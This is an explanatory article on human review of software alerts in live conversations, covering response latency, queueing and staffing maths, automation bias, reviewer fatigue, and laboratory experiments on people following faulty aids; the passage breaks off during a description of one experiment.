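# Human review of automated alerts during live conversations: response time, automation bias and the timing of intervention

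## How an alert reaches a person, and what counts as acting in time

In human review of automated alerts, software monitors conversations as they happen and alerts a person when one may involve danger or a breach of rules. The conversation may be an emergency call, a therapy chat, a pupil's session on a school laptop or an exchange with a chatbot. The software compares the words or sound with patterns of danger, such as suicidal intent, abuse or a caller describing a cardiac arrest. When the match passes some threshold, the software sends the alert, and the person judges whether it is right and what to do about it.

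Services add human reviewers because software misreads people, and because few people would let a score decide whether to send police to someone's door. But a chatbot answers in seconds and a caller can hang up at any moment, while a reviewer needs time to read and think. The reviewer may act too late to make a difference, or act promptly but add nothing to the software's assessment.

### One chat, minute by minute

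The following case and its times are invented. A woman opens a chat with a general-purpose chatbot at 21:40 and complains that she can't sleep. At 21:52 she writes that she intends to end her life tonight, after her flatmate leaves for a night shift at 23:30. The chatbot replies within seconds with a kind message and a helpline number. They exchange a few more messages, and she closes the chat at 22:01. Some weeks earlier, she had named her sister as someone the company may contact, an option some chatbots now offer.

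| Clock | What happens | Part of the latency | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:52–21:54 | Software scores the new messages and raises an alert | Detection | 2 |
| 21:54–22:09 | The alert sits behind other alerts | Queue | 15 |
| 22:09–22:13 | A reviewer opens it and reads back through the chat | Reading the context | 4 |
| 22:13–22:16 | The reviewer settles on contacting the sister | Deciding | 3 |
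| 22:16–22:17 | The company's system sends a text message | Delivery | 1 |
| 22:17–22:38 | The sister notices her phone and rings the flatmate, who knocks on the bedroom door | Recipient's response | 21 |

Response latency is the time from the event that should raise an alert to the moment a human decision takes effect. Here it is 46 minutes, measured from the woman's sentence to the moment the decision takes effect at the bedroom door. This includes any delay before the alert and after the reviewer's click. A detector that misses the first disclosure and reacts only to a later one therefore adds to the latency, even if everyone who handles the alert acts quickly.

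Human judgement took only seven of the 46 minutes, while the queue and the sister's phone took 36. The numbers will differ at other services, but hurrying the reviewer can never save more than the minutes the reviewer uses, and it leaves less time to think.

### Three deadlines

Whether 46 minutes was fast enough depends on what the reviewer hoped to change. To hold back or reword the chatbot's reply, somebody had to act within seconds, before the next message. To speak to the woman in the same chat, they had to act before the conversation ended, nine minutes after the disclosure, when the alert was still in the queue. There was time to prevent the harm itself until 23:30, and the flatmate knocked 52 minutes before that.

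An intervention window is the period in which acting can still change the outcome, and each deadline ends a different one. Once the chat is over, the reviewer can no longer ask the user a question, which is the gentlest option. The reviewer can then only contact a relative or the police, which is more intrusive and depends on other people.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a tidy way of writing this down for power-plant staff. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 manual for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task, starts from the whole window between the beginning of an event and the point where acting no longer helps. It subtracts the delay before staff receive and acknowledge the cue. The remainder is the time available, and the response has to fit inside it:

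time to understand and decide + time to carry out the action ≤ whole window − delay before the cue

In the chat, the delay is 17 minutes and the response takes 29. The window before the harm deadline is 98 minutes, which leaves 81 after the delay, more than enough for the response. But the conversation's nine-minute window closes eight minutes before the delay is over, so even the quickest reviewer could not have acted before the conversation ended. Only a much shorter queue could have helped, since even instant detection would have left the 15-minute wait. The manual also treats both times as uncertain, and it estimates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance of misjudging the situation.

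Real cases are less clear than this one. People rarely give a time, and when a chat goes quiet, the person may have left or may only have stepped away. Sometimes the deadlines coincide. If the danger lies in what the chatbot is about to write, the harm comes with its next message, before any human reviewer could get to the alert.

Software can take an interim automatic action, a reversible step, while a person reviews the alert. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes this pattern for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Pausing a bank transfer mostly just delays it, but pausing a chat with a frightened person affects that person, and reopening the chat can't undo ten minutes of silence. A milder interim action leaves the chat open and shows the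 helpline on the screen.

### Operators and reviewers

In the example, the alert went to a reviewer outside the conversation. Other services send it to someone who is already talking, such as an emergency dispatcher whose screen flags a possible cardiac arrest during a call. An operator is a person who takes part in the conversation and receives alerts about it. A reviewer is a person outside the conversation who reads it after an alert and decides what to do.

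The operator has no queue and little to read. A dispatcher, for example, has heard the caller, can ask whether the patient is breathing, and can act in the next sentence, which makes even the tightest deadline achievable. But the alert arrives while the dispatcher is listening, typing and talking, and often after they have formed their own opinion. A reviewer has no earlier decision to defend and, if the service allows it, can give the alert undivided attention. However, the reviewer hasn't followed the conversation, has to work from a transcript, and usually can't ask anyone questions.

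Doing a job and checking it at the same time can weaken the checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists role conflict among the factors that weaken oversight. Its example is a hiring manager who wants the best candidates and must also police the fairness of the software that ranks them. A dispatcher who has already decided that the caller's husband fainted is in a similar position when an alert contradicts that judgment.

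### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. They point to an older scale of automation on which, at one level, the computer acts if the human approves and, at the next level up, it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale presents this as one more increment, but Baum and Laux think the human's causal role changes in kind. For live conversations they seem clearly right, because when the person is late, the first system fails to act in time and the second acts unchecked.

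If the company requires a reviewer's click before any text goes to the sister, nobody warns her when the reviewer is slow. If the software instead sends the text at 22:04 unless a reviewer cancels it, a slow reviewer lets through an alarming message that no person has checked and that may have been triggered by song lyrics. Which default is worse depends on how often the alerts are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest kind and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

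The same person can have different kinds of control over different parts of one system. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can only adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand. Similarly, people can shape a chatbot's reply with rules they set in advance, but hardly ever while it is being generated.

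Oversight is synchronous if the person can intervene before an output takes effect, and asynchronous if the person reviews it afterwards and can only change the system's future behaviour. The length of the delay doesn't matter to Baum and Laux, who still call oversight synchronous, "with latency", when a person checks a batch of decisions overnight and releases them in the morning. The review at 22:09 was therefore asynchronous for the chatbot's reply but synchronous for the text to the sister. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a purely asynchronous case, in which university tutors read logs of students' chats with a learning assistant and comment on its answers.

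A reviewer who is in a position to act in time must also assess each alert. If the reviewer clicks "contact" on every one, the same messages go out as would have without the reviewer, but some minutes later. Faas and colleagues say that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. A reviewer who dismisses every alert provides no oversight either, and this is worse for the woman in the chat because no message goes out.

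A reviewer who approves everything may simply be working with good software. Baum and Laux argue that a watchful reviewer still contributes when approving a sound decision, because the same person would have stopped a bad one. But a log of approvals looks the same whether or not the reviewer was paying attention, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known faults among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

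### Words for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking and judgement. It can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong alert despite available evidence against it. Texting the sister would be a commission error if the woman had said, three lines earlier, that she was quoting a novel. (Nuclear engineers use the same terms more broadly, for necessary steps that people skip and harmful ones that they take.) A dispatcher may notice a cardiac arrest that the software missed, but a reviewer who sees only flagged chats cannot catch what the detector misses.

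Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a similar problem they call approval fatigue, in which people who face one permission request after another stop looking closely at what they are permitting.

The number of false alerts a reviewer sees depends on a few proportions, which are easiest to define with an invented example. In this example, 10 out of 10,000 conversations involve real danger.

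- The base rate, the share of all conversations that really contain the danger sought, is 0.1%.
- If the software raises an alert on nine of the 10, its sensitivity is 90%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that raise an alert.
- If it stays quiet on 9,890 of the 9,990 harmless conversations, its specificity is 99%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that raise no alert.
- Reviewers then receive 109 alerts, nine of them real. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases, is about 8%.

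A reviewer at this service who marked every alert as false without reading it would be right eleven times in twelve but would leave nine people without help.

### When a review is meaningful

Law and official guidance call human involvement "meaningful" when it is more than a formality, but they don't all set the same threshold. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Sterz and colleagues require the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. The test that suits live alerts draws on both. A review is meaningful if the reviewer has enough time, information, competence and authority to reach a different decision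 from the software's.

Reviewers need time to understand an alert as well as to respond to it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires the decision window to be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Where it isn't, the action should fall under limits that people set in advance instead of waiting for approval. Sterz and colleagues count a fast decision as a real one when somebody hits the stop button on a factory robot that is about to injure a worker, but they worry about a person who has only a few seconds to make sense of a warning that needs more. A dispatcher can understand "He isn't breathing" immediately, while a reviewer may need several minutes to read and interpret forty gloomy but ambiguous messages.

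The reviewer in the invented chat had seven minutes. If the screen showed only the flagged sentence, the reviewer lacked information, since a joke, a quotation and a plan can look alike in one line. If the reviewer had no training in suicide risk, they lacked competence. If company policy required contact whenever the score passed 0.8, the reviewer had no authority, and the seven minutes only added delay. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns several of these conditions into items an auditor can check, including a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, a measured average reaction time, and the right to halt the system without fear of reprisal.

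The test of whether a person made the decision applies to each alert, not to the service as a whole. The ICO describes a recruiting manager who reads the applications that software marks green and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Only the green candidates got a human decision, although the same person clicked on all the applications. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the top-scored alerts properly but clears the rest in bulk at the end of a shift has made a human decision only on the top-scored ones.

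Both *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommend that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. This common remedy fits live alerts badly, because reviewers see a chat only after software has flagged it, so their judgement can't be fully independent. A service can hide the score, the category and the highlighted sentence until the reviewer has written down a first opinion, but finding the worrying line unaided takes time.

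## Queues, error rates and the cost of waiting: what theory predicts

Before hiring reviewers, a service can estimate most of the factors that determine whether they will act in time: how rare the danger is, how often the software errs, how fast alerts arrive and how long people stay in a chat. The worked examples below use invented services and standard formulas from probability and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

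### How many alerts are real

The first section's example had 109 alerts from 10,000 conversations, nine of them real. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure for any service:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The first product is the share of conversations that are dangerous and raise an alert, and the second is the share that are harmless and raise an alert.

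At the rates in that example (a 0.1% base rate, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity), 100,000 conversations produce 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8% of the 1,089 alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewers spend about 91 hours reading, or roughly an hour for every real case.

Catching more real cases would barely change the percentage of alerts that are real. Perfect sensitivity would raise it to only 9%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth (99.9% specificity) would raise it to 47%. A higher base rate has a similar effect: if one conversation in a hundred were urgent, the original detector would reach 48%. A detector that works well on a crisis line can therefore perform poorly on a general chatbot, where urgent conversations are rarer.

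Specificity is higher when measured per message than per conversation. If software wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alert in about 4% of harmless forty-message chats.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the minimum condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewer time available. Large platforms can't come close to meeting this condition without software that selects what people should read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

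### How long alerts wait

If 60 alerts arrive an hour and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them takes 300 minutes of work an hour, exactly what five reviewers can supply. Five reviewers satisfy V × L ≤ C, but their queue would still grow without limit. Because alerts arrive at random, the reviewers are sometimes idle, and they have no spare capacity to make up the lost time when several alerts arrive together.

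The Erlang C model, which telephone engineers have long used to staff switchboards, predicts the wait. It assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate and join one line, and that identical reviewers each take the next one. Review times vary around their mean in an exponential pattern, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and no alert leaves the line unread. Let a be the average number of reviewers' worth of work arriving (here 5) and c the number of reviewers. The chance that an alert has to wait is

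P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

and the mean wait over all alerts is P(wait) × mean review time ÷ (c − a).

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Alerts that wait | Mean wait, all alerts | Alerts waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 2.9 minutes | 8% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 49 seconds | 0.6% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 17 seconds | under 0.1% |

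Near full capacity, small changes in volume have large effects on waiting times. If alerts rise by a tenth, to 66 an hour, the mean wait with six reviewers goes from 2.9 to 7.8 minutes. The average wait for people who texted the 988 Lifeline, the US suicide and crisis line, fell from nearly four minutes in October 2023 to 52 seconds in March 2024, although the number of texts was only 4% lower. A similar effect may explain this drop, but staffing may also have changed.

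*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies this model to human review. It treats review as too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. This test is lenient for live conversations. With six reviewers and a ten-minute window, the expected wait is well within the limit, but one alert in twelve still waits more than ten minutes.

The first assumption to fail is that alerts arrive at a steady rate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that texts to 988 grew by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, and that the time to answer texts and chats fluctuated. Shorter bursts also cause delays. Suppose a news story doubles the alerts to 120 an hour for half an hour. Six reviewers can clear 72 an hour, so by the end about 24 alerts are waiting and a new one will wait 20 minutes. Once the rate drops back to 60, the backlog shrinks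 by only 12 alerts an hour and takes two hours to clear. With eight reviewers, the backlog would have reached 12 and taken 20 minutes to clear.

Alerts wait longer on night shifts than a staffing plan suggests. With ten alerts an hour, a lone night reviewer is busy 83% of the time, the same as each of the six day reviewers, but the mean wait is 25 minutes. During the day, five others can keep taking alerts when one reviewer gets a long case, but at night every new alert has to wait until that case is finished. A second night reviewer would cut the mean wait to about one minute, but each would be idle more than half the time, which makes the expense hard to justify.

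Uneven cases make the lone reviewer's queue longer still. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of organisations in which people check AI drafts, splits the mean wait for a single server into three factors:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. At 83% busy, the first factor is 5. Erlang C assumes exponentially distributed review times, so v = 1, which gives the 25-minute mean wait. If nine alerts in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 41, because the reviewer has to call the police and stay on the line, the average review still takes five minutes, but the mean wait rises to about 85 minutes.

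A priority rule can help without extra staff. If six reviewers always take the highest-scoring fifth of alerts first, those alerts wait 35 seconds on average, and the rest wait 3.5 minutes instead of 2.9. For the night reviewer, the waits are 5 and 30 minutes. Total waiting time stays the same, so the rule helps only if the scores are good at separating urgent cases from the rest. A real case with a low score, perhaps because the person writes obliquely, waits longest, and during a burst it may not reach a reviewer at all.

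### Whether the chat is still open

Suppose the time left in a chat when an alert is raised is exponentially distributed with a mean of L minutes, so the chance that the user leaves in the next minute is the same however long they have already stayed. A reviewer who needs d minutes then finishes before the chat ends with probability exp(−d/L).

If L is 15 minutes, a five-minute response is in time for about 72% of chats. The reviewer in the first section, who reached a decision 24 minutes after the disclosure, would be in time for 20%. A response after one hour, OpenAI's target for some ChatGPT alerts, would be in time for 2%.

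Combining this with the queue lets us predict how often a service will finish a review before the chat ends. If detection is instant and reviews average five minutes, the figure is 74% with eight reviewers, 64% with six, and 33% with the lone night reviewer. Hiring more reviewers cannot raise it above 75%, because the review itself takes time.

How long real chats last depends heavily on who is talking. The 988 Lifeline reported mean contact times for March 2024 of about 14 minutes for calls, 30 for web chats and 51 for texts. If L takes these values, a five-minute response would arrive before the end of 69% of calls, 84% of chats and 91% of text conversations. But these people had come to talk to a counsellor. Two-person chats on Microsoft's Messenger averaged between four and five minutes in June 2006, according to *Planetary-Scale Views on an Instant-Messaging Network* (2008). At that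 length, a five-minute response would arrive in time for only about a third of chats.

Chatbot data are mostly measured in messages instead of minutes, and they contradict the assumption that the chance of leaving is constant. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, analysed 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users wrote again after 17.6% of first replies and after 73.5% of later ones. A reviewer therefore has a much better chance of reaching a user before they leave if the alert is on their fifth message than if it is on their first.

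A few conversations also run much longer than most. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes 531,044 conversations held on one day in October 2022 on Chai, a chatbot platform. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. If the chance of stopping were the same after every message, fewer than one conversation in a quadrillion would get that far. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found the same skew in a set of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, where the mean was 7.5 exchanges and the median was three.

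A service that relies on the average can therefore badly misjudge how many chats it will reach in time. If 80% of chats have five minutes left on average and 20% have 55, the overall mean is still 15 minutes, but a five-minute response arrives before the end of only 48% of chats instead of 72%. A one-hour response reaches 7%, more than the simple formula predicts, because a few people are still there.

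It is also hard to tell when a chat has ended. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how long users took to reply in publicly shared conversations. With the longest 1% of gaps excluded, the mean was 26 minutes on ChatGPT and 16 on Grok, though a minority of very long gaps still raises these averages. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of households' browsing records, found a median of 13 seconds between two successive loads of the same ChatGPT conversation. If the household had opened another conversation in between, the median was 82 minutes. Someone who has been quiet for half an hour may come back, and a message left in the chat might still reach them, though perhaps not before they come to harm.

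### How much evidence to wait for

So far, the alert has been assumed to go off at a fixed point, but the software can also wait for another message to be more certain. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to test a hypothesis while the data are still coming in. To apply his method, the software estimates after each message how much more likely a person in danger would be to send it than anyone else, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. If the product rises above an upper threshold, the software raises an alert. If it falls below a lower threshold, the software treats the chat as harmless.

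The bars follow from the error rates the service will accept:

- upper bar ≈ (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate
- lower bar ≈ miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

With a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the upper threshold is 90 and the lower one is about 0.1. The odds of danger started at 1 to 999, so even a product of 90 raises them only to 90 to 999, the same probability of about 8% as before.

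Suppose that a typical message from someone in danger triples the product, and that messages come every two minutes. The product then reaches 90 after a little over four messages. Raising the threshold from 90 to 900 cuts false alarms to a tenth, but reaching it takes about two more messages, or four minutes. With L = 15, about a quarter of the chats that were still open will end in that time. The number of alerts falls from 1,089 to 190, of which 47% are real.

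Whether that is a good trade depends on the queue, because a later alert can get a faster human response when reviewers are short of time. With so few alerts, the six day reviewers would have almost no queue. That saves 2.9 minutes of the four-minute delay, so a person sees each case about a minute later than before. For the night reviewer, the mean wait drops from 25 minutes to under one, so even after the delay a person looks at the case about 20 minutes sooner.

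Wald's test needs fewer messages on average than any other test with the same error rates, but only if the software knows the ratios and the messages are independent. Messages in a real chat aren't independent, and ten gloomy ones about the same bad day are much less evidence than ten separate signs. The test also has no deadline. If the woman in the first section's example has said that her flatmate leaves at 23:30, the software should accept weaker evidence as that time approaches. Danger may also begin after the product has reached the lower bar and the software has cleared the chat, so it has to start counting again. Some sentences, such as a plain statement that somebody will end their life tonight, are enough evidence on their own.

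### When review beats acting at once

A service could also skip the reviewer and let the software act on every alert. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, offers a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting faults, based on how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how serious the consequences are, and how likely a fault is beforehand. For live alerts, the comparison has to be between the software alone and the software with a reviewer, and it has to include the benefit lost while the reviewer reads.

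Let p be the positive predictive value, B the benefit of acting at once on a real case, and H the harm of acting on a false one. A share q of the benefit survives the delay. The reviewer removes a share r of the false alarms, wrongly dismisses a share m of the real cases, and costs k per alert. Then, per alert:

- acting at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H
- acting after review is worth p(1 − m)qB − (1 − p)(1 − r)H − k

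Review is better when

(1 − p)rH > pB[1 − (1 − m)q] + k

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to delay and wrongly dismissed alerts, plus the cost of the review.

Suppose p = 8% and a reviewer removes 90% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10% of real cases. Each review subtracts 1 point. The action is sending police to the user's home, with B = 100 and H = 20, and the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth (q = 0.9). The left side is 16.6 and the right side is 2.5, so review is clearly better. The service gains 3.6 points per alert with a reviewer and loses 10.4 without one, so if it had no reviewer, it would do better to ignore the alerts altogether.

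With the same alerts and the same reviewer, the action could instead be showing a helpline number in the chat. This helps less (B = 20) and does little harm to someone who doesn't need it (H = 0.5). It only works while the user is still there, so q is 0.72. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 1.6. Acting at once gains 1.1 points per alert, while reviewing first gains nothing.

The two cases differ mainly in H, so a service should not have one policy for all its alerts. The numbers are invented and nobody can measure B or H precisely, but the conclusion for the police visit holds even if H is much lower than assumed. With the other values unchanged, H would have to fall from 20 to about 3 before acting at once became the better choice.

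The cost k also obscures the delay that each reviewed alert causes for those behind it. In the six-reviewer queue, going from 60 to 66 alerts an hour adds about 56 minutes of total waiting per extra alert, nearly all of it for other alerts. Lykouris and Weng account for this by sending a post to human review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay its review would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They show that the usual fixed thresholds do badly when arrivals and staffing fluctuate, because reviewers get too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. An uncomfortable consequence of using their rule for crisis alerts is that whether a person reads someone's chat depends on how many other people are in trouble that night.

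### Adding an interim automatic action

The police visit and the helpline number don't exclude each other. The software can show the number at once while a reviewer decides about the police. If the interim action adds a benefit g in real cases and does harm h in false ones, it improves on plain review when

p × g > (1 − p) × h

At p = 8%, the benefit must be at least 11.5 times the harm. The helpline number meets this threshold, with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 0.5. Combining the two actions would be worth 4.8 points per alert, more than either alone, if their benefits added up fully. The true figure will be lower, because some people who ring the helpline would no longer need the visit. The benefit g also includes whatever the interim action preserves until the reviewer can act. For example, withholding a chatbot's reply that contains instructions for self-harm prevents a harm that no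 later review could undo.

Pausing the whole chat is a harder case, because the harm of a pause grows with the queue. At this positive predictive value, eleven of every twelve paused users are in no danger. They would be locked out for about eight minutes with six reviewers on duty, and for half an hour with the lone night reviewer. A pause can also lead users to leave before a reviewer can intervene. On Chai, adding one second to the chatbot's response time cut the mean conversation length by 3%, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Chen and colleagues studied first exchanges on a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. In the slowest tenth, with a median wait of 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask a second question than in the fastest tenth. These were ordinary users, and people in crisis may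 behave differently, but silence seems unlikely to make them stay.

*SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied when no reviewer can get to the alert in time. That is sensible when an AI agent wants to delete files, since the agent can ask again later. The rule gives less guidance when a user is suicidal, because denying a police visit and denying the chatbot's next reply can both harm people. A service has to decide for each action which default does less harm, and the inequality above is one way to decide.

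### Tired reviewers

All these calculations treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The assumption is also common in the research. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when AI systems should pass cases to people, lists it as a limitation and notes that if accuracy falls as the backlog grows, passing on too many cases makes people slower and less accurate. Lykouris and Weng assume that a human reviewer always judges a post correctly.

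*Flow-by-Flow*, however, cites research on patent examiners who had less time per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Reviewers who hurry also shorten the queue, so a manager who tracks only waiting times would see an improvement.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a coding agent whose risky actions go to a person for approval. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When all 125 test actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced that share to 42%, because the smaller load left the reviewer more reliable on the dangerous ones.

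Each day reviewer in the queue example handles ten alerts an hour. At that rate, this curve starts to bend after two and a half hours and reaches its floor after six and a half. Suppose a reviewer at the floor judges one alert in five properly and clicks "contact" on the rest. The police visit, worth 3.6 points per alert with a fresh reviewer, now loses 9.0, which is nearly as bad as having no reviewer. If the tired reviewer clicks "dismiss" on the rest instead, the value is just below zero, about the same as switching the alerts off.

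Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data, so the hours mean little. A real reviewer also makes mistakes when fresh, may recover after a break, and may tire sooner from reading about suicide than from approving shell commands. The result that fewer reviews can be safer than more also follows from the steep decline Turan assumed, and experiments are needed to measure how steep the decline is in people.

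## Laboratory experiments on following and ignoring alerts

Turan's simulation had to rely on an assumption about how often a tired reviewer lets something dangerous through. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often real people follow a faulty aid, mostly in experiments with students at simulated cockpits and control panels. Even people who are rested, warned and well informed follow many wrong alerts.

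### Wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges. They pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into its red zone.

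Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed which key to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any prompt at a glance.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The experimenters scored these omission errors leniently, treating any button press, even a wrong one, as evidence that the student had noticed the event. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six wrong instructions, and one followed none.

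The 41% is the stronger finding because it can be compared with how the group without an aid handled the same events. The 65% has no such comparison because that group received no wrong instructions to follow.

The aid also improved the students' overall performance, from 84 correct responses per 100 events without it to 89 with it. It prevented many slips and caused a smaller number of errors, nearly all of them where the aid itself failed. An emergency service that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore see it rise after installing an alert system and not notice that dispatchers had become worse at catching the cases the software misses.

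Professional pilots made the same kind of error in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before take-off, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides a warning message. When the warning system falsely announced a fire, almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

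### Why people follow

Researchers have offered several explanations for why people fail to check automated aids carefully. Checking takes effort, and people may skip it when the aid is usually right. They may trust the aid more than it deserves. They may treat it as a colleague who is already doing the job, and feel less responsible. Or they may carry out the checks without paying attention.

Students in the cockpit experiment followed the aid even though they underrated it, believing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Excessive trust, at least in its simplest form, therefore does not explain their behaviour. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but they gave these estimates afterwards, and a student who had spotted the wrong instructions would both follow fewer and report more.

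Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions. This correlation was stronger (0.66), but the same objection applies because the question again came at the end. In a second experiment by Skitka, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Perhaps each partner left the monitoring to the other, or the co-pilots may have been busy with the multiplication problems they also had to do.

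*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on effort. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants, chosen at random, had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This requirement made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

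Trust also played a larger role in their results than in the cockpit experiment. Participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced their answers. Those sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

Suppose a reviewer of crisis alerts can contact a relative with one click but has to write a paragraph to justify dismissing an alert. The service may have good reasons to want that paragraph, such as a later inquiry, but the requirement also gives the reviewer an incentive to agree with the software, because agreeing takes less time. Asking for the same paragraph whether the reviewer acts on the alert or dismisses it would remove that difference.

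Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined attention more closely in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and could repair it if they accepted the diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to open a few readings. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 11 students accepted it.

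The experimenters stopped the simulation at that moment and asked the students what they had checked. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

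Ten of the 11 errors came from not taking in the evidence, and one from weighing it badly. This fits a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which connects automation bias to complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Eleven people is a small sample, but the four who looked at the evidence without taking it in should worry anyone who audits live review, because a log of how far they scrolled would have made them appear thorough. The same log would have identified the other six.

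The explanations don't exclude each other. Effort and attitude affect whether people look for contrary evidence, while attention affects whether looking does any good.

### When false alarms teach people to wait

The opposite failure is to respond late to a correct alert, or not at all. Engineering psychologists distinguish two habits that an alert system creates. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is relaxing when it doesn't. For example, a dispatcher shows compliance by starting instructions for chest compressions because the screen flashes, and reliance by no longer listening for signs of cardiac arrest because the screen is blank.

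In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they lower the chance that an alert is real, while misses should reduce reliance because they lower the chance that silence means safety.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because students had to work out its value and compare it with limits that changed every 30 seconds. It went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid for detecting these failures, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that missed most failures but never raised a false alarm, and one had an aid that caught every failure but often raised false alarms.

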